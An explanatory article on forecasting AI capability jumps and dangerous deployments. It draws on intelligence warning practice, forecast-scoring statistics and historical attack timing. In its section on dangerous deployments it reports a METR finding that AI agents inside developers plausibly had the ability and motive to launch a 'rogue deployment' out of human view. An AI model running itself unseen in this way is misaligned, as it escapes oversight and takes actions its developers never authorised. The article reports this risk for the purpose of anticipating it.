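# Short-, intermediate- and long-range warning indicators for AI capability jumps and dangerous deployments

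## What warning indicators are and how they are sorted by time

A warning indicator is an observable sign expected to appear before a particular event. Bank regulators watch withdrawals, weather forecasters watch radar, and since about 1948 American intelligence agencies have kept lists of the steps a hostile state would probably take before going to war. More recently, people have begun to look for signs of two events in artificial intelligence (AI): sudden rises in what AI systems can do, and decisions to deploy a dangerous system. A sign helps only if it comes early enough for someone to act on it, so designers of warning systems often sort indicators by how far ahead they warn. Whether such indicators can predict the two AI events is a separate question from whether they can predict when the events will happen.

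### The basic terms

A target event is the event people want warning of. For example, the US National Weather Service issues severe thunderstorm warnings for storms with hail at least one inch across or winds of at least 58 miles an hour, regardless of how much lightning they produce. The severe storm is the target event, and its definition is precise enough that anyone can check afterwards whether and when it happened.

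Suppose a forecaster has learned that a certain radar pattern tends to come before large hail. The pattern is an indicator even on days when it doesn't appear. When it appears on her screen at 3:00, she has an indication, which is evidence that the indicator has occurred. She may still conclude that no severe storm is coming. If she concludes that one is coming and immediately tells the people in its path, she has given a warning. If the hail reaches them at 3:40, the lead time was 40 minutes.

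The terms come from military intelligence. Cynthia Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), a textbook written for American analysts in the early 1970s, defines an indicator as a step that an adversary "should or may take in preparation for hostilities", and an indication as information that the step is under way. That information can be a confirmed fact, a fragment of a report or the absence of something usual. For Grabo, a warning is a conclusion drawn from such evidence, and nobody can confirm or refute it until it is too late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies the distinction between indicator and indication to AI systems that escape human control.

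Grabo wrote that analysts compile an indicator list from three sources: logic and long precedent (any army must supply its troops and order them to attack), knowledge of the particular state's doctrine, and the state's behaviour in a recent crisis. She thought no amount of theory could replace the third. Analysts of AI have rather little evidence of this kind, because there are few past jumps or dangerous deployments to learn from. Grabo also expected a major crisis to involve only a small part of the steps on a full list, and observers to notice only some of those, so a mostly blank list is weak evidence of safety. The CIA's *Indication and Warning* describes a more basic limit. Analysts can break a foreseeable event, such as a Soviet mobilisation, into parts and list signs for each, but they cannot do this for an event nobody has thought of.

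### Capability jumps

A capability jump is a rise in measured AI ability that exceeds the earlier trend by a stated amount within a stated time. It can be defined more exactly as a step, where a single model scores well above the trend line; a change of slope, where the line itself becomes steeper; or a threshold, where scores pass a fixed mark. Steady progress will also cross a threshold, so a crossing is not necessarily a jump, but people concerned about danger often care more about the level reached than the speed of reaching it.

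The choice of definition greatly changes the date of the event. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts a change of slope in April 2024, after which the best score rose about 90% faster. According to its *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the pace went from about 8 points a year to about 15. Anyone can try the other definitions on the same period using the dated scores that Epoch AI published.

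| Definition of the jump | What meets it first after GPT-4 (March 2023) | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Change of slope | Epoch AI's fitted break in the trend | April 2024 |
| One release beats the previous best score by at least 3 points | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 24 May 2024 |
| The same, by at least 4 points | o1-mini (OpenAI) | 12 September 2024 |
| The same, by at least 5 points | o1 (OpenAI) | 17 December 2024 |
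| Best score reaches 150 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 |

These dates span sixteen months, even though they are based on the same data. A sign that appeared in the summer of 2024 would have been a warning under some of these definitions and too late to be one under others.

The step rule is especially sensitive to small differences in score. All three releases in the table beat the older trend, which would have yielded only about two points in three months. But Gemini 1.5 Pro gained 3.99 points on the previous best model, missing the four-point threshold by a hundredth of a point. Epoch AI's error range for its score runs from about 125 to 134. A step may also fail to last. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, treats that model as a leap above trend but allows that later models could return to a slower pace once the computing power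 used for them returns to its own trend. That would count as a jump under the step definition but possibly not under the slope definition.

A change of slope has a different weakness. Analysts cannot detect it when it happens, because they need many later scores to fit the second line, and the result depends on the measure and the fit. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, counted in the time a skilled human would need. On that measure, Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024. A forum post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, instead put the change in February or March 2024. The best-known explanation for the faster progress is the arrival of models built to reason step by step before answering, but the post points out that the first of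 these, o1-preview, came out only in September 2024.

The acceleration looks fairly well supported. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of it in three of four measures, and two separate straight lines best predicted unseen data. The exact month is much less certain. The method in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* assumes a single breakpoint, though Epoch AI acknowledges in the paper that real accelerations might be more gradual. Such a method would assign a single month even to a speed-up that built over a year.

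### Dangerous deployments

A dangerous deployment means putting an AI system to use, inside or outside the company that developed it, when it can cause severe harm and the safeguards are inadequate. Deployment is a decision, not a measured result like a capability jump. People can bring it forward, delay it or limit it to a few users, and an indicator that tracks only test scores will miss those choices. Either event can happen without the other, since a company can leave a much stronger model unused or make an old model dangerous by removing its safeguards.

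*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), separates three stages that people often conflate: when a capability first exists, probably within the developer; when it is used in products and workflows; and when it measurably affects society. The gaps between these stages vary enormously. Productivity gains from electricity in American factories came two to four decades after its first adoption, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of launch. Sarma and colleagues conclude that security measures should be based on demonstrated capability, since a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists.

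An AI model can be dangerously deployed through internal use alone. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to unpublished information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises one conclusion, that AI agents already at work inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running on their own without people knowing. METR judged this possible but did not report that it had happened. Because a dangerous deployment could begin during internal use, the public release date is a poor stand-in for its start date. If a company starts using a model internally in March and releases it in June, a warning in May comes a month before the release but two months after internal use began.

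### The three warning horizons

A warning horizon is how far ahead an indicator is meant to warn. Short-range here means up to three months, intermediate-range three months to two years, and long-range more than two years. (METR calls its measure of task length a "time horizon", which is an unrelated idea.)

These limits are a working division, because the field has not agreed on one. Older fields lack agreed definitions too. Grabo wrote that strategic warning has no single accepted definition. She took it to mean the earliest possible warning, perhaps weeks or months ahead, and tactical warning to mean that the attackers are already moving. She then asked whether a warning on the afternoon of 20 August 1968, hours before Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia, would have been strategic or tactical. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article from the US Army War College, describes a planning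 session at which officers argued for more than 90 minutes over what would count as an unambiguous sign of coming war. Weather forecasters have clearer tiers, but these are scaled to storms. An outlook covers up to a week, and the National Weather Service typically issues a watch two to six hours before the storm.

| Horizon | AI indicator | Why it might warn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Investment in chips and data centres | Pays for the computing power behind later models | Investors can be wrong |
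| Long | Computing power used to train the largest models | Larger training runs have tended to give better models | Necessary for new abilities, not sufficient |
| Intermediate | Share of AI research that AI systems carry out | Could speed up the development of later models | Hard to measure, especially from outside |
| Intermediate | Length of task that AI agents finish unaided | Tracks the ability to work without supervision | Tests may not resemble real work |
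| Short | Results of pre-release tests for cyber or biological abilities | Bear directly on a finished or nearly finished model | Success in a test may not carry over to a real attack |
| Short | Wider use of an unreleased model inside its developer | Exposure to the model grows before any release | Outsiders seldom see it |

Sarma and colleagues recommend watching most of these signals but don't assign them time horizons. They rate computing power and capital investment as highly robust, meaning that the signals are consistent and independent of one another, and they state explicitly that this does not mean the signals predict dates well. They consider the automation of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid capability gains, but the evidence for this indicator is weaker. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's discussion of the subject in a February 2026 risk report and found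 that a staff survey on the use of AI models gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. The problems it cited included the sample size, the framing of the questions and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such surveys.

American indicator lists once had long-, intermediate- and short-range sections, but according to Grabo most had dropped them by the time she wrote, because experience had shown that such labels were of doubtful use and sometimes dangerous. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia had moved to the border in early May 1968, more than three months before the invasion. One regiment reportedly received its basic load of ammunition on 9 May, normally a very late step, but the ammunition was then withdrawn. By contrast, all the preparations for suppressing the Hungarian revolt in 1956 took a few days. Analysts removed some long-range signs,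 such as a programme to build submarines, from the lists altogether because they were so loosely connected to any particular war.

The same could happen with AI. Data-centre construction might continue for years without leading to a capability jump, and a company under pressure could test and release a model within weeks. So a horizon is best read as a guess about lead time, which can be checked against the record of actual events.

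### Why sorting by time is attractive

Indicators are still worth sorting by how early they warn, because some responses take longer than others. Sarma and colleagues point out that retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance need years of legislative and administrative work, so a government that waits for mass layoffs will have them ready too late. Research programmes and pools of trained staff are also slow to build. A company can hold back a release or cut off access to a model quickly, but few would accept the losses for long on the basis of an investment figure. Early warnings are therefore better suited to starting slow preparations that will probably be useful anyway, while emergency measures that cause large losses if the alarm is false are better left for late warnings. In exercises from 2024 that Sarma and colleagues cite, participants' recommendations changed dramatically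 with the lead time they believed they had.

Intermediate signs can prompt an intermediate response, such as a change of plan. For example, Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revisit any assumption that advanced AI is far off once AI systems automate more than half of AI research. However, they are wary of automatic tripwires. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

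Storm alerts follow this pattern. The National Weather Service tells people to be aware at the outlook, prepare at the watch, and take cover at the warning. *What Is the Difference Between a Thunderstorm Watch, Warning?*, an explainer in the aviation magazine *Flying*, attributes the scheme largely to two variables, the time until the event and its certainty. In weather, certainty rises as the event approaches. An outlook issued days ahead is based only on conditions that favour storms, while a warning is based on a storm seen on radar or reported by a spotter.

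Anyone who saves the most drastic measures for the latest signs is assuming that signs generally become more reliable as an event approaches. Grabo called this belief one of the most widespread misconceptions about warning. In many of the cases she knew, evidence became scarcer shortly before an attack. Large troop movements and supply operations are hard to hide, and they often start weeks or months ahead. The last steps are staff meetings, inspections and an order, which give outsiders little to notice. Analysts who expected clearer evidence could mistake the lull for a sign that the danger had passed.

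AI partly fits both patterns. Pre-release tests examine the model that might cause harm, which investment figures cannot do, so late evidence should be better in that respect. But the decision to start using the model may be as private as an order to attack, and outsiders may learn the test results only when the company chooses to publish them. The assumption that signs improve as an event gets nearer could therefore hold for a model's capabilities but not for the timing of its deployment. If the assumption is right, which can be tested, short-range indicators should catch more events than long-range ones at the same rate of false alarms, and should predict their dates more accurately.

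## How to score a warning that carries a date

To compare early signs with late ones, analysts need a rule for marking each warning right or wrong, and the rule has to include time. Suppose an analyst raises an alarm on 1 January and a capability jump follows on 20 April. The alarm was false if it covered the next three months, but correct if it covered the next year. Before anyone knows the outcome, the analyst therefore has to write down the target event, the reading that counts as an alarm and the dates between which the event should fall. A minimum lead time is also useful, because an alarm an hour before a model's release leaves no time to act.

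### Hits, misses and false alarms

Under such rules, every period falls into one of four groups. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 quarters, 10% of which contain a jump. The alarm has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%.

| | Jump in the quarter | No jump | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 (hits) | 180 (false alarms) | 260 |
| No alarm | 20 (misses) | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

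Both rates come from the table's columns, since the alarm sounded in 80 of the 100 quarters with a jump and in 180 of the 900 without one. Someone who has just heard an alarm needs the top row instead. Of the 260 alarms, 80 came before a jump, so the chance of a jump is 31%. The other 69% of alarms were false, even though the false-alarm rate is only 20%. People who confuse these two percentages can badly misjudge an indicator.

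Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives the answer without a table:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 80/20 = 4. The odds of a jump were 1 to 9 before the alarm and are 4 to 9 after it, a probability of 4/13, or 31%. If no alarm sounds, the ratio is 20/80, and the probability falls from 10% to about 3%.

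Now suppose another alarm also has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, but covers a whole year. If each quarter has an independent 10% chance of a jump, the chance of at least one jump in a year is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

| Window | Base rate | Probability after an alarm | Probability after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | 10% | 31% | 3% |
| Year | 34% | 68% | 12% |

The two alarms have the same diagnostic value, but the quarterly alarm is a weak warning and the yearly one a strong warning, only because their base rates differ. The yearly alarm is no better for dating the jump. If it is equally likely to sound whichever quarter the jump will come in, the chance of a jump in the three months after it sounds is only about 20%.

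An analyst cannot build a yearly alarm by combining four quarterly ones. If each quarterly alarm has an independent 20% chance of sounding falsely, at least one will sound in 59% of years without a jump.

Combining indicators can help if their errors are independent. Two such alarms, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would have a combined ratio of 16 and raise the quarterly probability to 64%. But if the second alarm only repeats the first, perhaps because both depend on the same benchmark, the probability stays at 31%.

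### A separate ROC curve for each lead time

Most AI indicators are quantities, such as the length of the tasks an agent can finish, and someone has to choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more events but produces more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold.

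For example, suppose an indicator stood at 9, 6 and 5 before three quarters with a jump, and at 7, 4, 3 and 2 before four quarters without one. An alarm at 8 or above would catch one of the three jumps, with no false alarms. An alarm at 5 or above would catch all three, with one false alarm. The area under the curve combines all the thresholds into one number, the probability that a randomly chosen quarter with a jump has a higher reading than a randomly chosen quarter without one. Here the quarter with a jump has the higher reading in 10 of the 12 pairs, so the area is 0.83. An area of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an area of 1 is perfect.

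A single area under the ROC curve doesn't show how far ahead the indicator warned. Medical statisticians faced this problem when judging a one-time blood test by the deaths that followed over many years. In *Time-Dependent ROC Curves for Censored Survival Data and a Diagnostic Marker*, Heagerty, Lumley and Pepe (2000) proposed a separate curve for each length of follow-up. The curve for time t compares patients who have died by t with those still alive. Both groups change as t increases, so the area can change too. Kamarudin, Cox and Kolamunnage-Dona (2017) reported in *Time-dependent ROC curve analysis in medical research* that many researchers still used one standard curve and ignored time.

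*A comparison of landmark methods and time-dependent ROC methods* (Bansal and Heagerty, 2019) distinguishes two ways of counting events. An analyst can count every death up to a given date, which tests whether a marker predicts death by that date, or only deaths at about that date, which comes closer to testing whether the marker predicts when death will occur.

They applied the second method to 775 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. One blood protein, measured at the start of the trial, had an area of 0.62 for deaths at one year, 0.58 at three years and 0.53 at five. Platelet count had its highest area at three years, though the difference from one year was well within the error range. Age stayed at 0.56 or 0.57 throughout. So markers don't all lose accuracy at the same rate, and the best one at a short horizon may not be the best at a long one.

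The trial also shows why a statistical link is not enough. For each of the four markers most strongly linked to death at one year, patients one standard step higher on the scale had a death rate about 50% higher. Yet the markers' areas under the curve were only about 0.6, which Bansal and Heagerty considered poor predictive performance.

An AI analyst could use quarters in place of patients. She would take the indicator's reading at the start of each quarter, then compute one area for jumps within three months and another for jumps between three months and two years later. To compare a short-range indicator with a long-range one, she could set both to the same false-alarm rate, say 20%, and see which catches more events. She would have less data than a study of many patients because AI has only one history. Ten years contain 40 separate quarters but only five separate two-year windows. If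 she started a new two-year window every quarter, the windows would overlap and a single jump could count eight times.

### Scoring stated probabilities

The ROC area depends only on the order of the readings. A forecaster who stated 2% before every quiet quarter and 3% before every jump would have a perfect area of 1, though her probabilities before the jumps were far too low. The Brier score also depends on the size of the probabilities. For a yes-or-no event it is (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

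Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the score for weather forecasts. He added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his scores are twice those on the scale used here. In his example, a forecaster gave ten probabilities of rain, and it rained three times. The forecasts scored 0.095 (0.19 on Brier's scale). Always stating 30% would have scored 0.21, and always stating 0% would have scored 0.30. The forecaster evidently knew more than how often it rains, but someone who knew only that would still have done better by stating the base rate than by always predicting the likelier outcome.

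Brier also checked calibration in a longer series of 85 forecasts. Rain became more frequent as the stated probability rose, so the forecasts were informative. But the high ones were much too confident, since it rained only about half the time when the stated chance was 80% or more.

Brier wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to state anything but their real opinion. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p. Her expected score is

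q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the last term, so she does best by reporting exactly what she believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. Absolute error isn't strictly proper, because a forecaster who believed the chance of a disaster was 30% would expect her best score from reporting 0%.

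In the example of 1,000 quarters, a forecaster who states 31% after each alarm and 3% otherwise has an average Brier score of 0.075. Always stating the 10% base rate scores 0.090. Stating 100% after each alarm and 0% otherwise scores 0.200, more than twice as bad as ignoring the alarm.

Over yearly windows, the base rate is closer to 50%, and stating it every time would score 0.226. The forecaster who uses the alarm correctly scores 0.150, which is worse than her quarterly score, but Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to the same situations. Forecasters therefore often use a skill score, which measures the improvement over a reference forecast. Here it is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the base-rate score, which comes to 17% for the quarterly alarm and 34% for the yearly one. However, a forecaster can sometimes improve her skill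 score by misreporting her beliefs. For the Brier skill score, this advantage becomes negligible only as the number of independent forecasts grows, so it can still matter where there are few events.

Different measures can give the same forecasts very different scores. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* describes weather forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts that still had substantial skill on day 10 by ROC area, but none after day 8 by the Brier score. For heavy rain, which had a base rate of 2%, skill was 0.65 by ROC area and 0.06 by the Brier score, where 0 means no skill and 1 means a perfect forecast. A warning system for a rare AI event can therefore have a good ROC area even if most of its alarms are false.

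### Forecasts of a date

Many forecasters give a spread of possible dates for an event, where the Brier score needs a probability for one fixed window. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to such forecasts. Let F(t) be the stated probability that the event will have happened by time t, and let x be the time at which it happens. The scorer works out the Brier score for every possible deadline and adds them up:

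CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ x})² dt

The term 1{t ≥ x} is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. Gneiting and Raftery point out that the CRPS has the same units as the outcome, so the error in a forecast date is measured in months or years. If the forecaster names a single date, the CRPS is the time between that date and the real one.

A forecast that names a single date has to be quite close to the truth to beat one that spreads its probability over a range of dates. Suppose an event happens 12 months after two people make their forecasts. The first named month 9 and scores 3 months. The second spread her probability evenly over the next 24 months and scores 2 months, the better score. Had the first forecaster named month 11, he would have scored 1 month and beaten her. If the event had come in month 20, his original forecast would have scored 11 months and hers 4.7.

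The formula needs one adjustment for events that may never happen. If a forecaster puts 10% on "never", her F levels off at 90% and her penalty keeps growing. The scorer therefore has to choose a cutoff date for the sum without knowing the outcome.

### Forecasts whose window is still open

A forecast that an event will happen by 2030 can be proved right early, but it can't be proved wrong until 2030 is over. Statisticians call an observation censored if it ends before they learn the outcome. Suppose ten forecasters each gave a different event a 50% chance of happening within two years, and three of the events have happened after one year. A forecast can settle early only if its event occurs, so an analyst who counts only the settled forecasts will find three events out of three and could mistake this for evidence that 50% was much too low. Counting the other seven as failures would be the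 opposite mistake, because those events still have a year in which to happen.

The analyst can wait until every window closes or use survival analysis, which accounts for how long each forecast has run. Suppose the ten forecasts began at different times and all have run for at least a year. For three of them, the event happened in the first year, a rate of 30%. Four of the remaining seven have run for the full two years, and for one of those four the event happened in the second year, a rate of 25%. The estimated chance of an event within two years is then 1 − 0.70 × 0.75, or 47.5%, close to the 50% the forecasters stated. This assumes that the three forecasts still running will turn out like the four that have finished.

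When a forecast spreads probability over a range of dates, the scorer can calculate its CRPS up to the present. After six months without an event, the forecaster who spread her probability evenly over 24 months has a penalty of an eighth of a month, while someone who named month 3 has a penalty of three months.

If a company reveals only that it began using a model internally sometime between March and June, the analyst has an interval instead of a date. *Discrimination performance in illness-death models with interval-censored disease data* gives ROC methods for medical records with this problem. If the company cancels the model, deployment can no longer happen, much as a patient who dies in an accident can no longer die of cancer. *Evaluating the ROC performance of markers for future events* (Pepe, Zheng and colleagues, 2008) discusses which ROC methods can handle such competing risks.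 An analyst who dropped cancelled models from her records would overstate how often models reach deployment.

### When a warning justifies action

Whether to act on a warning depends on the cost of acting and the loss it would prevent, as well as the probability of the event. Meteorologists have long used a simple cost-loss model for this decision, which Richardson traces to the early twentieth century. Suppose acting costs C and prevents a loss L. If the probability of the event is p, doing nothing costs pL on average, so the rule is to act when p is greater than C/L. L should include only the damage that the action would prevent.

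Richardson cites studies that put the ratio at 0.125 for gritting winter roads and 0.03 for protecting raisins as they dry. A road authority should therefore send out its lorries once the chance of ice passes about 13%, even though most trips may prove unnecessary. Someone preparing for a catastrophe may have good reason to act at a much lower probability.

In the earlier example, the probability is 31% after the quarterly alarm and 68% after the yearly alarm, so an action that costs 40% of the loss is worth taking after the yearly alarm but not after the quarterly one. An action that costs 2% of the loss is worth taking without any alarm. The quarterly alarm should change a decision only if the action costs between about 3% and 31% of the loss, and the yearly alarm only if it costs between about 12% and 68%.

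This is why the best alarm threshold differs between horizons. If C/L is 40%, the analyst needs a likelihood ratio above 6 to justify acting on a one-quarter warning, but only about 1.3 for a one-year warning, so she should wait for a much higher reading before sounding the quarterly alarm. The costs also differ between horizons. Holding back a model for a year costs more than holding it back for three months, while training safety staff may cost less, and avoid more of the loss, if it starts early. Repeated false alarms can also lead people to stop responding, which is a reason to set the threshold somewhat above C/L.

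An early warning may leave time to wait for better evidence before acting. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) extends the cost-loss model to include this option. In its example, the organiser of an outdoor event on Saturday can cancel on Thursday or, at a higher price, on Friday. Say that cancelling costs 30 on Thursday and 40 on Friday, that bad weather would cost 100, and that Thursday's forecast gives a 50% chance of bad weather on Saturday. Under the simple rule, the organiser should cancel on Thursday, because 50% is more than 30/100.

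But suppose Friday's forecast is equally likely to put the chance at 90% or 10%. If the organiser waits, she will cancel at 90% and go ahead at 10%. Her expected cost is half of 40 plus half of 10% of 100, or 25, which is less than the 30 she would pay on Thursday. Jewson and colleagues tested their full version of this rule on simulated temperature forecasts, where it led to better decisions than three simpler rules.

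An AI company could reason in a similar way and put off expensive restrictions until test results are in. Waiting works only if better evidence arrives before the event. It may not, as Grabo found with wars and as the secrecy of internal deployments suggests. People who don't expect useful new evidence in time should apply the simple rule now.

### Few events and many candidate indicators

All these formulas use a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, and a short record can't establish either precisely. Suppose an indicator appeared before all five known events, for an observed hit rate of 100%. An indicator with a true hit rate of 55% would have about a 5% chance of matching that record, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. The one-sided 95% lower bound is therefore 55%, so the indicator could still miss almost half of all events. Ten hits in ten events would raise the bound to 74%, and raising it to 90%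 would require 29 in 29. At one event every ten quarters, 29 events would take more than 70 years.

Quiet periods are more plentiful, but even if an indicator gave no false alarm in 20 quiet quarters, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14% at the same level of confidence. At that rate, an indicator that caught every event would have a likelihood ratio of only about 7, and an alarm would raise the quarterly probability of an event from 10% to 44%. More than half of the alarms from an indicator with a flawless record could therefore still be false.

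The problem gets worse if analysts choose the indicator after looking at the events. Suppose there are 100 signs that have nothing to do with capability jumps, each present half of the time. Each has a 1 in 32 chance of being present before all five jumps, so on average about three of them will be. If the signs are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least one will be. Those signs would also be present in about half of the quiet periods, which would reveal that they don't predict jumps, but a researcher who studies only the run-up to the five jumps wouldn't see this.

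The number of candidates is often larger than it seems. Twenty indicators, three thresholds, three horizons and five definitions of a jump make 900 combinations, and an analyst who reports only the best one has given very weak evidence. She should choose the whole combination in advance and test it on later events. If she can't wait, she should at least report how many combinations she tried and require a better record from the best one. With 100 candidates that are each present half of the time, a common correction for multiple tests would require 11 hits in 11 events for significance at the usual 5% level.

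### The warning paradox

Successful warnings can also distort the record. If a company finds that a new model could help attackers, delays its release and strengthens its safeguards, the harm may never occur. Someone who later compares alarms with events will count that warning as a false alarm. The table uses the same 1,000 quarters, this time for an event that people can prevent, and shows what happens if they respond to every alarm and avert 75% of the events the alarms predict.

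| | Nobody acts | People act on every alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 80 | 20 |
| False alarms | 180 | 240 |
| Misses | 20 | 20 |
| Neither alarm nor event | 720 | 720 |
| Measured hit rate | 80% | 50% |
| Measured false-alarm rate | 20% | 25% |
| Measured likelihood ratio | 4 | 2 |

The alarm is equally good in both columns, but its measured diagnostic value has halved. If people averted all 80 events, the measured hit rate would be zero. Bank supervisors distort their own records in this way when they act on signs of a coming crisis.

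Forecasts can also bring about the events they predict. A widely believed forecast of a capability jump may attract the investment that makes the jump possible, or persuade a rival to release a model early. The forecast will then look more accurate than it would have if nobody had read it. Sarma and colleagues list this tendency among the limitations of current methods for forecasting advanced AI.

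One partial remedy is to make forecasts conditional. A forecaster can give one probability of severe harm if the company releases the model with its present safeguards and another if it waits for better ones, and only the forecast whose condition comes true is scored. Some forecasting projects link such questions into trees. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions for a different reason, which is that decision-makers can't tell from a single probability whether their actions would change it. But the company's choices can bias the score. If the company knows more than the forecaster and holds back the models it finds most dangerous, the released ones will be safer than she expected, and her forecasts of harm after release will look too high.

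Another approach is to score an intermediate event that occurs before anyone intervenes. For example, a forecaster might predict that a model will pass a certain test of hacking ability before release. If the company then delays the release, the forecast can still be scored fairly on the test result. But no one learns whether passing the test would have led to harm.

Finally, the people who run a warning system can record what anyone did about each alarm, and when, so that analysts can look separately at the alarms nobody acted on. In the example, if people ignored alarms at random, 31% of the ignored alarms would still come before an event, which is the correct rate. But managers are probably more likely to ignore an alarm that looks weak for other reasons, so the ignored alarms would tend to make the indicator look worse than it is.

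## What intelligence case histories show about warning time

Intelligence services were predicting when events would happen long before anyone wanted such warnings for AI, and enough of the American record is public to show how accurate the predicted dates were. In *Strategic Warning*, a 1972 article in the CIA's in-house journal, Grabo used that record to dispute the common belief that an analyst who can tell an attack is probable can also tell when it is coming.

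Official documents supported the belief that the evidence is best just before an attack. The American military's dictionary defined strategic warning as notice that hostilities "may be imminent". A 1966 national estimate stated that intelligence would probably give no warning of a Soviet intention to attack until a few hours beforehand, if at all. Grabo had often seen the evidence thin out before an attack. She thought that people who held this belief would learn the wrong lesson from a surprise. They would blame slow reporting and try to speed it up, when the better evidence had come in weeks earlier.

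### Why the date is the hardest thing to judge

Once large, visible troop movements are over, the attacker can strike more or less when he likes. Grabo could recall no case in which analysts clearly established that an enemy's supply preparations were complete, partly because heavy supply traffic usually continues after the fighting starts. Analysts tended to treat the arrival of troops as the end of preparations, and even when they were right that an attack was coming, they sometimes expected it too soon.

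The attacker may not know the date either. Barton Whaley's 1969 study of deception and surprise in war, which she cites, included 162 operations with a planned starting date. About 44% of them started late, 5% early and 51% on schedule, so a spy who copied the date from the enemy's plans would have been wrong almost half the time. Weather and administrative trouble were the most common causes of delay. The Germans postponed their 1916 offensive at Verdun nine times because of the weather. Whaley was studying surprise, so his cases may not represent attacks in general, and his percentages add up to 100%, so they exclude operations that the planners cancelled.

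Politics also makes the date of an attack harder to predict. Leaders who hope that a threat will be enough may keep an army waiting for weeks after it is ready, and then only knowledge of their thinking helps predict the date. The date is also easy to change. Once troops are in position, the order to attack can go out just a few hours ahead, and a commander who suspects a leak can pick another day.

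Patterns in past dates are a weaker guide to timing than they seem. Soviet operations in Hungary in 1956 and Berlin in 1961 both began in the early hours of a Sunday, and some American analysts came to expect Sundays. The 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia began on a Tuesday night. But where a rainy season or spring thaw stops armies from moving overland, an attack is very unlikely until the ground dries.

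For each of seven attacks in the article, the table compares the date observers first had some reason to expect it with the date it happened.

| Attack | Reason to expect it | Attack began | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany on the Netherlands, Belgium and France | Hitler's first chosen date, 12 November 1939 | 10 May 1940 | 6 months |
| Soviet Union on Japanese forces in Manchuria | Japanese estimate that Soviet forces would be ready after 1 August 1945 | Night of 8–9 August 1945 | 8 days |
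| China's main offensive in Korea | Chinese political warning, 3 October 1950 | Late November 1950 | About 8 weeks |
| Soviet Union and allies on Czechoslovakia | Main deployments largely complete by 1 August 1968 | Night of 20–21 August 1968 | Almost 3 weeks |
| North Vietnam in northern Laos | US forecast, first week of October 1969 | Mid-February 1970 | 4 months |
| North Vietnam in northern Laos | Build-up from October 1971 | Mid-December 1971 | About 2 months |
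| North Vietnam in South Vietnam | Attack thought likely from mid-February 1972 | 30 March 1972 | 6 weeks |

All seven attacks came later than an impatient observer would have guessed, but the gaps ranged from eight days to six months, so an analyst could not have corrected for them by adding a standard delay. Grabo warned that attacks also sometimes come early.

A long wait can also make analysts doubt an attack they were right to expect. In October 1950, American and UN troops were driving north through Korea, and Washington analysts assumed that China would intervene early, while there was still territory to save. As the weeks passed, they became more convinced that the time for intervention had passed. In the week before American troops first met Chinese forces, the national warning committee judged it increasingly likely that China had decided against open intervention. Over the next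 month, analysts collected plenty of hard evidence that a major Chinese operation was coming, but almost none about its timing.

American analysts did better before the Six-Day War of 1967. By 1 June they had reported that Israel was ready to attack successfully with little or no warning, but they didn't know which day it would attack. Israel gave several thousand soldiers leave for the weekend of 3–4 June and attacked on Monday, 5 June.

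Grabo ranked four judgments by how far she trusted them. She thought analysts have a good and sometimes excellent chance of telling whether an enemy is preparing to attack. They can say with less confidence that the preparations are probably complete, and with still less when they will be. She put least trust in predictions of when the enemy will strike. The equivalent questions for AI are whether a company is building a dangerous model, whether the model is ready, when it will be ready, and when the company will start using it.

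American estimates of a Soviet attack on NATO eventually moved towards her view. According to the successor to the 1966 estimate, the useful evidence would appear earlier. After the main deployments, analysts would be much less likely to detect anything further, and a final warning would depend largely on luck.

### Crying wolf

In the winter of 1939–40 Hans Oster, the deputy head of German counterintelligence, told the Dutch military attaché in Berlin about nearly every date that Hitler set for attacking the Netherlands, and about the postponements. Hitler reportedly postponed the attack 29 times. In May 1940 Oster gave a week's notice of the real date, but the Dutch did not put their forces on alert, although the Belgians did after receiving many false alarms of their own.

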